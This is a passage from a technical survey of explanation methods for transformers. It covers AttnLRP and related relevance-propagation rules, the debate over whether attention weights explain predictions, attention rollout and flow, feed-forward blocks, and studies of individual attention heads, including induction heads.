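$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

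apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The values receive the other half. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys. For products, this is the same result as Chefer and colleagues' normalisation, since that also halves the scores, but the methods treat softmax differently.

AttnLRP replaces softmax with its linear approximation at the actual scores. If $z_i$ is a score and $s_i$ is the weight that softmax computes from it, the score receives

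$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

This rule doesn't pass on all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because softmax produces weights of $1/N$ for $N$ tokens even when all the scores are zero. They treat this default output as a hidden bias, which can absorb relevance as an ordinary bias does.

AttnLRP gives token A 0.93 and token B 0.04 in the two-token head, with the query again treated as a constant. These are half the gradient-times-input scores, because the rule halves the product and, as Arras and colleagues prove, the softmax rule is gradient times input. The hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.77 of the output's 1.73. The halving doesn't affect the ranking in a single head, but in a whole transformer it reduces the relevance that goes through attention relative to what follows the skip connection.

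Trying to keep the missing relevance can make the explanation numerically unstable. One alternative copies each weight's relevance to its score, and another divides the hidden bias equally among the scores. If a score is zero, either method can give it relevance that the next step must divide by zero or a tiny constant. Achtibat and colleagues tried both in an explanation for Llama 2, using their own rules everywhere else. Some relevance values reached $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and frozen weights stayed between −4 and 4.

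AttnLRP's rule for normalisation has the same effect as freezing the standard deviation. Heat maps for vision transformers are noisy, so AttnLRP also changes the rule for many of their linear layers. The modified rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as a neuron's output. In the earlier example with contributions of 6 and −5.9, counting the positive contribution twice shrinks the factors from 60 and −59 to $12/6.1=1.97$ and $-5.9/6.1=-0.97$. The amount of extra weight needs adjusting for each model and dataset.

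### What AttnLRP gained

Achtibat and colleagues published the following comparison in 2024. The first three columns give the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and the other for removing the most relevant first. A larger area is better. The last two columns show how often the highest-ranked token was in the marked answer to a question.

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, answers (%) | Flan-T5 XL, answers (%) |
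|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68 | 10 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91 | 94 |
| Frozen weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50 | 91 |
| Frozen weights, with noise reduction | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96 | 94 |

On the vision transformer, adding noise reduction to frozen attention weights raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. Replacing the frozen weights with AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend frozen attention weights for vision transformers when speed matters. Noise also affects deep convolutional networks, so most of the improvement came from addressing a problem both designs share.

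AttnLRP brings a larger gain on the language models, but not necessarily because of attention. On Flan-T5, which uses standard attention and fairly simple feed-forward blocks, accuracy rose by only three points compared with frozen weights. On Mixtral, it rose from 50% to 96%. Mixtral's feed-forward blocks multiply two computed quantities, and a softmax weights the contribution of each of several such blocks. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large difference to these additional operations, so a rule developed for attention may be most useful in other parts of the model.

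AttnLRP did not score highest on every measure. For Mixtral, the overlap between positively scored tokens and the marked answer was 0.72, compared with 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses attention scores. Ranking an answer token highly also shows only that the explanation is plausible, since the model may have used other parts of the text to find the answer.

### Finding the subject of a verb

The verb test of Arras and colleagues offers clearer answers. It uses about 29,000 real sentences and a parser to identify their subjects, and it counts only cases where the model chose the correct verb form. Each method explains the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms.

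The comparison included frozen-weight LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit starts from each block's direct contribution to the final score. It divides the attention blocks' contributions among the tokens, again with frozen attention weights, but doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions any further back. The table again gives the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

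| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-weight LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Norm of gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, and ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2. On BERT base, AttnLRP only matched the simple gradient norm. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families. Llama's feed-forward blocks, like Mixtral's, contain products, which may help AttnLRP there. But AttnLRP also beat frozen weights on both BERT models, whose feed-forward blocks don't contain products.

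The best methods performed about as well on the larger GPT-2 and Llama models as on the smaller ones, but both versions of LRP did worse on the larger BERT model.

Finding the subject is also easier than dividing relevance correctly. AttnLRP assigned only 39% of the positive relevance to the subject when explaining the smaller Llama model. The correct share may be below 100%, since other words can influence the verb form, but a user who reads the full heat map will see much more than the subject highlighted.

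Small mistakes in a benchmark can change the results considerably. An earlier benchmark of the same kind treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb had a different subject. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on it for GPT-2 small, measured as the average of 1/rank for the subject's highest-ranked token. Arras and colleagues found a score of 0.81 when they used the correct subjects.

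AttnLRP doesn't require special software for every layer. For a product $ab$, a program can compute $0.5ab$ normally, compute another $0.5ab$ that the backward pass treats as constant, and add them. The output is still $ab$, but the gradients are half as large. With similar changes to the other operations, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the AttnLRP scores. In timings on two models, this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

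### Does LRP predict what happens without a token?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and records the change in output. The paper questions both the rule that splits relevance equally between the factors of a product and the rule for softmax.

One objection to dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product is that two networks computing the same function can get different explanations. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. If a network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, equal division gives $x_3$ a relevance of 12 and the other inputs 6 each. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ receives 12 and the others 6 each.

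You et al. found the same effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier that used attention without softmax. Without softmax, the network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing pixels, so a method can give consistent explanations and still fail to predict those effects.

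A standard transformer applies softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's rule has a flaw, but it doesn't show how often the flaw distorts explanations of ordinary language models.

To test softmax, You et al. removed tokens from film reviews through BERT's attention mask, so the remaining tokens shared the removed tokens' weight, as in the two-token head. On short reviews, scores from frozen weights had an average correlation of 0.52 with the effects of removal, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with frozen weights in only some layers, the correlation improved most for the middle and later layers.

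The problem may come from the linear approximation of softmax, which describes small changes in the scores, while removing a token is a large change. But the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the product rule, because freezing the attention weights changes both by giving all the relevance to the values.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72. No method can match all three effects and still divide an output of 24 among the inputs. Conversely, when several words carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect.

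This weakness appears in You and colleagues' own results. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, in both directions, and measured the gap between the two curves. On long reviews, the gap was 6.75 for frozen weights and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. On short reviews, the three methods were close, at 0.79, 0.83 and 0.78. The method that best matches the effect of removing single words is not always the best at predicting the effect of removing many.

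Papers from 2026 do not agree on one solution. HiLRP's baseline rule still splits the relevance of attention's product equally between the two factors. DeltaTrace explains how the output changes when particular tokens are replaced, rather than the output itself. This brings it closer to leave-one-out, but its scores depend on the replacement.

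## What do attention maps leave out?

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation that needs none of these rules. The model already computes them, and for each token they are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to show as a heat map. Many papers presented such maps as explanations, assuming that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption and started a long dispute.

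### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace mostly tested recurrent networks, not transformers. Their main model, a bidirectional LSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns this average into a prediction.

They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that handled each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. In an LSTM, the hidden state at any word can carry information about the whole text, so a large weight at "waste" may reflect other words in the review.

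Next, the researchers changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. For one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste". Another set of weights highlighted "was" instead, but the predicted probability that the review was positive remained 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. A systematic search found very different weights with nearly the same output for many texts in most of the datasets. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words almost determine a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

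Very different attention maps can produce almost the same output. Suppose three hidden states would produce outputs of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 if each received all the attention weight. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. The results are close because each hidden state would produce a similar output on its own.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with experiments on the same kind of LSTM. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had computed them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

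Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If equal weights do nearly as well as trained ones on a task, showing that shuffled weights also do well proves little about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

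Their next experiment partly supported Jain and Wallace. They successfully trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was clearly different.

To test whether the original weights were still better in some way, they imposed each set of weights on a small network that processes each word without its context. They used models whose attention differed even more from the original. The table gives the F1 scores.

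| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the small network more than weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, but they could still accurately describe the model that produced them. An LSTM can carry information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then give that state a large weight. That weight correctly describes how the LSTM combined its hidden states, but it is useless to a network that sees only the word "was". Wiegreffe and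 Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their alternative models should worry anyone who wants a faithful one.

Later experiments suggest that how easily attention can be changed without changing the predictions depends on training and on the task. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adding a masked-word prediction task to the training made this harder. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of producing different attention failed on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Binary classification may be an unusually easy case because the model reduces a whole text to one number.

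### What carries over to transformers?

The numbers from these LSTM experiments can't be applied directly to transformers, which have many attention layers, several heads in each, and skip connections around them. But different attention weights can produce the same output in transformers too. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that this is true of a head when the text has more tokens than the head's vectors have entries. In the original transformer, those vectors have 64 entries, and most paragraphs have more than 64 tokens.

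If three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The same paper proposes "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. Both sets of weights then become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers no longer add up to 1, so they are harder to read as shares.

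Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. The queries and keys of a trained transformer produce only one of the possible sets of weights, and the proof doesn't show that the model could easily have produced another.

### The vectors behind the weights

The weights also leave out the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token $i$ as

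$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn a token's vector into its value, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the matrix that the block applies to the heads' joined outputs. One proposal is to measure the length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector $f(x_j)$ of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.8, which is twice as long, although its weight is a quarter as large.

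In BERT, the length of the transformed vectors varied by about 22% around the average within a typical head. Common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A map of the weights therefore does not show one way BERT reduces the influence of common words.

Measuring vectors by length still leaves out their direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, although both look important. Direction also determines which output a token supports, while the attention weights are the same whichever word we ask about. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies each token's contribution by the column of the output matrix that belongs to the word being predicted. Suppose the column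 for "has" is (0, 1) and the column for "have" is (1, 0). A token that contributes the vector (4, 0) adds nothing to the score of "has" and 4 to the score of "have". A token that contributes (1, 2) adds 2 to the score of "has" and 1 to the score of "have".

Translation can be used to test this, because people have marked which German word corresponds to which English one. Ferrando and colleagues compared these human-marked links with those that different methods found in the attention from the translation to the source sentence. The error rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 26.0% for contributions to the predicted word's score. On a larger multilingual model, it was 96.4% for the weights and 27.3% for the score contributions. These figures come from the best layer of each model, which a user without marked links would have to guess.

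### Tokens that draw attention but add little

Kobayashi and colleagues also explain a strange pattern in BERT. Many heads give large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kevin Clark and co-workers had earlier found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to the separator when no other token is useful to it.

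Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can still add almost nothing if it puts most of the weight on a token with a very short transformed vector. For the separator, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, so the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be. Full stops and commas showed the same pattern more weakly. A map of the weights makes the separator look like one of the most important tokens, even though it contributes little.

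Tokens that collect attention in this way are called attention sinks. In text generators, the first token often becomes one, whatever it is. Some vision transformers have a related problem, where a few patches of plain background acquire unusually long vectors and draw attention from the whole image. One remedy is to add spare tokens, called registers, that can take over this role. Another is to add 1 to the denominator of softmax, which allows all the weights to be small at once. Two tokens with scores of −3 then each get a weight of about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

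Explanations that measure contributions instead of weights can still highlight these tokens. Arras and colleagues looked at heat maps for five sentences on Llama, made with ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues that uses the transformed vectors. The maps highlighted both the subject of the verb and the token that marks the start of the text. Five maps can't show whether this token influenced the choice of verb form.

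### Attention through several layers

In the second layer, a head attends to vectors that the first layer has already mixed with information from other positions, rather than to the original tokens. Every further attention block mixes the vectors again, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 10 may reflect information that position 5 has gathered from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* finds that tokens mix heavily but keep part of their identity.

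In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the class token's attention weights with the effect on the prediction of replacing each word with a placeholder. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. In the higher layers, the weights were almost uniform.

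Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. It first averages each layer's matrix over the heads, giving $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, and adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ reaches position $i$ after $L$ layers. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and two layers:

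$$\bar A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

With the skip connections, these become

$$\hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

and the first row of their product is (0.64, 0.36). In the second layer, position A gives 80% of its attention to position B. Rollout nevertheless assigns 64% of the result to token A, because A's own vector passes through the skip connection and position B had already taken in much of A.

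Attention flow, a second method from the same paper, treats the weights as pipe capacities. It calculates the largest flow that can run from a position in the last layer to each input token. In the example, 0.6 can reach token A through position A and 0.4 through position B, for a total of 1.0. For token B the limits are 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The method calculates each token's flow separately, so the results don't add up to 1.

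Abnar and Zuidema's last-layer correlation rose from 0.29 with raw attention to 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The improvement was far smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, when it classified film reviews. There, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow, and Deiseroth and colleagues ruled flow out for large language models because of the computation it requires.

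### What rollout assumes

The rollout formula doesn't include the class or the predicted word. The attention matrices are also the same whichever class we ask about, so rollout gives the same map for every class.

Rollout also gives the skip connection and the attention block equal shares, which greatly overstates the block's contribution if the skip connection carries a vector of length 10 and the block adds one of length 1. It ignores value vectors, so an attention sink counts in full. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore presents its results as properties of the rollout matrix, not of the exact vectors inside the transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is still worth keeping because attention matrices are part of the route by which patches reach the class token, while gradients give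 a less direct view of that route.

In models with a causal mask, rollout is biased toward earlier tokens. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. With three tokens and two layers, rollout for the third position assigns shares of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 to the first, second and third tokens. The first token gets more than the second only because more positions can attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

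Deiseroth and colleagues adapted rollout to text generators by adding the answer to the prompt and collecting attention only from the answer's positions. On the OpenImages photographs, rollout's precision was 43.6%, lower than assigning equal relevance to every patch and far below AtMan's 65.5%. Many maps had strong artefacts at the last two image patches, and Deiseroth and colleagues suspected that the causal mask produced them. On SQuAD, rollout scored 23.1%, much better than equal relevance, but AtMan scored 73.7%.

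### What the feed-forward blocks add

A feed-forward block changes every vector between one attention block and the next, and rollout leaves this out. These blocks never move information between positions, but they can change how much each token contributes to a vector. Suppose the vector at one position is (2, 1), where the first entry came from token A and the second from token B. If the feed-forward block outputs (−2, 0), the skip connection adds this to the original and leaves (0, 1). The vector now contains nothing from A, but rollout still assigns A its full share.

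*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Mor Geva and co-workers, offers an influential account of what these blocks do. Without biases, the output of the block is

$$o=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of learned weights. The formula resembles attention, with $k_i$ as a key and $v_i$ as a value, but training fixes both, and no softmax forces the coefficients $m_i$ to add up to 1. The paper conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value raises the scores of words likely to follow that pattern.

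Ferrando and colleagues found values that fit this idea. One raised the scores of singular nouns after "this" or "that", so after "William described this" it favoured "movie" over "movies". A second did the same for plural nouns after "these" or "those", and a third for singular verbs. Only a small share of the values helped consistently with such choices. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds these memories almost as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into simpler features.

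An attention map can't show any of this. If a feed-forward block supplies the singular form, the map shows at most where the block's input came from.

### How methods deal with feed-forward blocks

ALTI-Logit combines the score contributions described above with a correction for mixing. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model predicts the word "time", and the vectors at positions 2 and 3 contribute 10 and 4 to its score. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the one at position 3, so its contribution is $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$. Like rollout, the method finds these proportions by multiplying together one matrix per layer, but it calculates the matrices from the transformed vectors instead of from the attention weights alone.

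Suppose a word's score is 10 and the feed-forward blocks contribute 4 of it. ALTI-Logit's token scores then add up to only 6 (apart from biases), and the heat map doesn't show which words led the blocks to contribute those 4 points. This doesn't necessarily ruin the ranking of tokens, as the method's results for GPT-2 in the verb test show.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit, which corrects for mixing, with a simpler version that treats every vector as if it still stood for its original token. The simpler version generally matched the grammatical evidence about as well, and both did better than gradients or deleting words. ALTI-Logit had an advantage mainly when the relevant word was far from the prediction. The researchers recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool to use alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

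Other methods include the feed-forward blocks. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the measurement of vector lengths to these blocks and finds that they change how much each position draws on the others. LRP can include them too, but Arras and colleagues report that early LRP software for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks.

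### Attention weights inside other methods

Some researchers now use attention weights as one part of an explanation. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, which makes the result specific to a class. They set negative derivatives to zero and average over all heads and layers. They then calculate Shapley values from these products, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

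The method was tested on BERT by masking the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how far the output for the class fell. A larger fall is better because it suggests that those tokens mattered more to the output.

| Method | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all attention weights | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Class token's attention weights | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
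| Class token's weights times derivatives | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

The version that uses only the class token's attention did about as well as SHAP, which needs many forward passes. In a second test, which kept only the highest-ranked tokens, SHAP did better on IMDb reviews. Eggen and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values of the model's output for texts of up to 15 tokens. On those texts, the exact values produced a fall of 0.301, compared with 0.209 for the attention-based version.

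The Shapley calculation contributes nothing to that version. It defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their products, so a token with a product of 0.3 adds 0.3 to any group, and its Shapley value is also 0.3. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this. The improvement over raw attention comes from using the class token's weights and the derivatives.

Attention weights have also been added to TCAV, a method that tests whether a network uses a concept such as "striped" to classify images. The original TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal vectors for images with the concept from those for images without it, which gives a direction that represents the concept. It then counts how often moving an image's vector in that direction would raise the score of a class such as "zebra".

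The new version calculates this effect for every image patch and weights it by the class token's attention to that patch, which also produces a map of where the concept matters. But the weights can reverse the result. If moving two patches in the "striped" direction changes the class score at rates of 0.4 and −0.3, the average effect is positive. With attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is $0.04-0.18=-0.14$, and the image counts as evidence against the concept. If the second patch is an attention sink, its large weight is a poor measure of its contribution to the classification.

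## What have single attention heads been found to do?

A head's attention maps can follow a regular pattern across thousands of sentences, even if a single map may explain one prediction poorly. Such patterns are one reason people believe that heads have learned particular features or tasks. Researchers also look for information in the vector a head outputs, and they switch heads off to see what the model loses. These methods can give conflicting results. For example, a head may attend to the subject of every verb even though the model still chooses the right verb form when that head is switched off.

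### What a head's output contains

*Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020) is the only study that Deiseroth and colleagues cite for the belief. Jo and Myaeng examined seven pretrained models from the BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and ELECTRA families, with 48 to 384 heads each. For every head, they took the 64 numbers it produces at one position, the class token in BERT and ELECTRA and the last token in the GPT models. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from those numbers alone. The ten properties included the tense of the main verb, whether the subject was plural, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

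The best heads for different properties were in different layers. For example, heads in lower layers did well at predicting sentence length, and heads in upper layers at detecting swapped words. Jo and Myaeng joined the outputs of BERT base's 12 best heads for each property, which gives a vector as long as the output of a whole layer. Probes did better with this vector than with the output of the best layer. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.2% for the number of the subject, and from 25.2% to 73.1% for identifying which of 1,000 words the sentence contained.

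But the study doesn't support the idea that each head does one task. When Jo and Myaeng averaged each head's accuracy over three syntactic and five semantic properties, heads that did well on one group also did well on the other. They concluded that individual heads capture both kinds of information. This test could easily miss specialisation, since a head with accuracies of 90% and 50% on two properties has the same average as one with 70% on both. Jo and Myaeng also treat swapped words as a semantic matter when they compare layers but as a syntactic one when they compute the averages.

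The usual objection to probes is that they detect information whether or not the model uses it. A head may pass on information about tense that an earlier layer computed, and later layers may not use it. Jo and Myaeng didn't switch any heads off, so their results can't show which heads the models needed.

### What heads attend to

In 2019, Kevin Clark and co-workers compared BERT's attention with the grammar of the text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes some of the heads that Clark's team found. Some link verbs to their direct objects, such as "baked" to "cake". Others link nouns to words like "the", or pronouns to the people they refer to, such as "her" to "lawyer".

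Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) set explicit criteria for the roles of attention heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They trained transformers to translate from English and studied the 48 heads of the encoder, which reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbour, either the previous token or the next one, at least 90% of the time.

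"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" counted a head as syntactic if its largest attention weight matched a grammatical relation at least 10% more often than a simple rule did. The rule always picks the most common relative position for that relation, which can work well because many related words are next to each other. In the English–Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time and the rule 41%. The gap was smaller for finding the noun an adjective describes, where the best head was right 82% of the time and the rule 72%.

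A third kind of head attends to rare words. Every model had one such head in its first layer. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, not counting sentences containing only very common words.

A head can also seem to do one task when it is following a simpler rule. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, one head gave the adjective an average attention weight of 0.76. When the researchers inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the same head attended mainly to "of", because it had been attending to whichever word came just before.

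Another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective, but it didn't generalise to sentences where a verb or another noun gave the clue. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the clue in all of these versions. But a reliable attention pattern doesn't show whether the model needs the head.

### How many heads does a model need?

Voita and colleagues tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. To encourage it to close gates, they added a penalty to the ordinary translation loss:

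$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. On WMT, the full model scored about 30 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered that score by only 0.15 points. On subtitles, the researchers removed all but four encoder heads and lost 0.25 points.

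The heads with positional and syntactic roles lasted longest. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, every role the researchers had identified was still present. This supports the view that these roles matter for translation. But the encoder kept training as it lost heads, and roles moved from one head to another. For example, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations. The remaining heads therefore don't show exactly what each head did in the original model.

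Also in 2019, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed heads from trained models without retraining them. They could remove many heads with little loss in performance, and some layers still worked with a single head. Kadem and Zheng report that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little when tested one at a time, and that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important.

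These results are the main objection to the idea that every head has a function the model depends on. However, they are based on average scores, which can hide rare but useful functions. If a head matters in only one sentence in a hundred, removing it will barely change the average.

Heads that a trained model can do without may still have helped it during training. Voita and colleagues pruned a WMT translation model from 144 heads to 26, across every kind of attention, and its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of 26 heads reached only 28.4.

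Some designers now use the differences between heads to save computation. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched a small Qwen3 model for heads that retrieve details from long texts. They kept full attention for those heads and gave the others linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. With full attention in an eighth of the heads, the model handled long texts about as well as one that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. They retrained the model after the change, so here too some functions may have moved.

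### Induction heads

The best-understood attention heads are probably induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. More generally, after A B … A, it makes B more likely.

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it. In "Marie Curie", this earlier head adds to the vector for "Curie" the information that "Marie" came before it.

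When the model reaches the second "Marie", the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that came after "Marie". The key at "Curie" matches, so "Curie" gets a high attention score. If that score is 5 and ten other tokens score 0, softmax gives "Curie" about 94% of the attention. The head then turns the value at "Curie" into an output that makes "Curie" more likely as the next token.

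This works even if A and B are random tokens that have never appeared together in training. Researchers can therefore test for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence twice, so that only the repetition helps to predict the next token.

Catherine Olsson and co-workers studied induction heads in 2022. As Rivière and Trott recount, these heads emerge during training at about the time when models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. In-context learning also got worse when Olsson and co-workers switched induction heads off. This is stronger evidence than the timing, which could be a coincidence because other parts of the model are changing too. They described their evidence as causal for small models with only attention layers and correlational for larger models that also have feed-forward blocks.

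The evidence for what induction heads do is stronger than for most other heads because their attention pattern, the information they copy and the loss when they are missing all indicate the same function. In large models, though, the evidence from the loss is weaker.

### Compensation after an ablation

Switching off a head can make it look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct next word. If switching it off causes a later head to add 2 more than before, the score falls by only 1.

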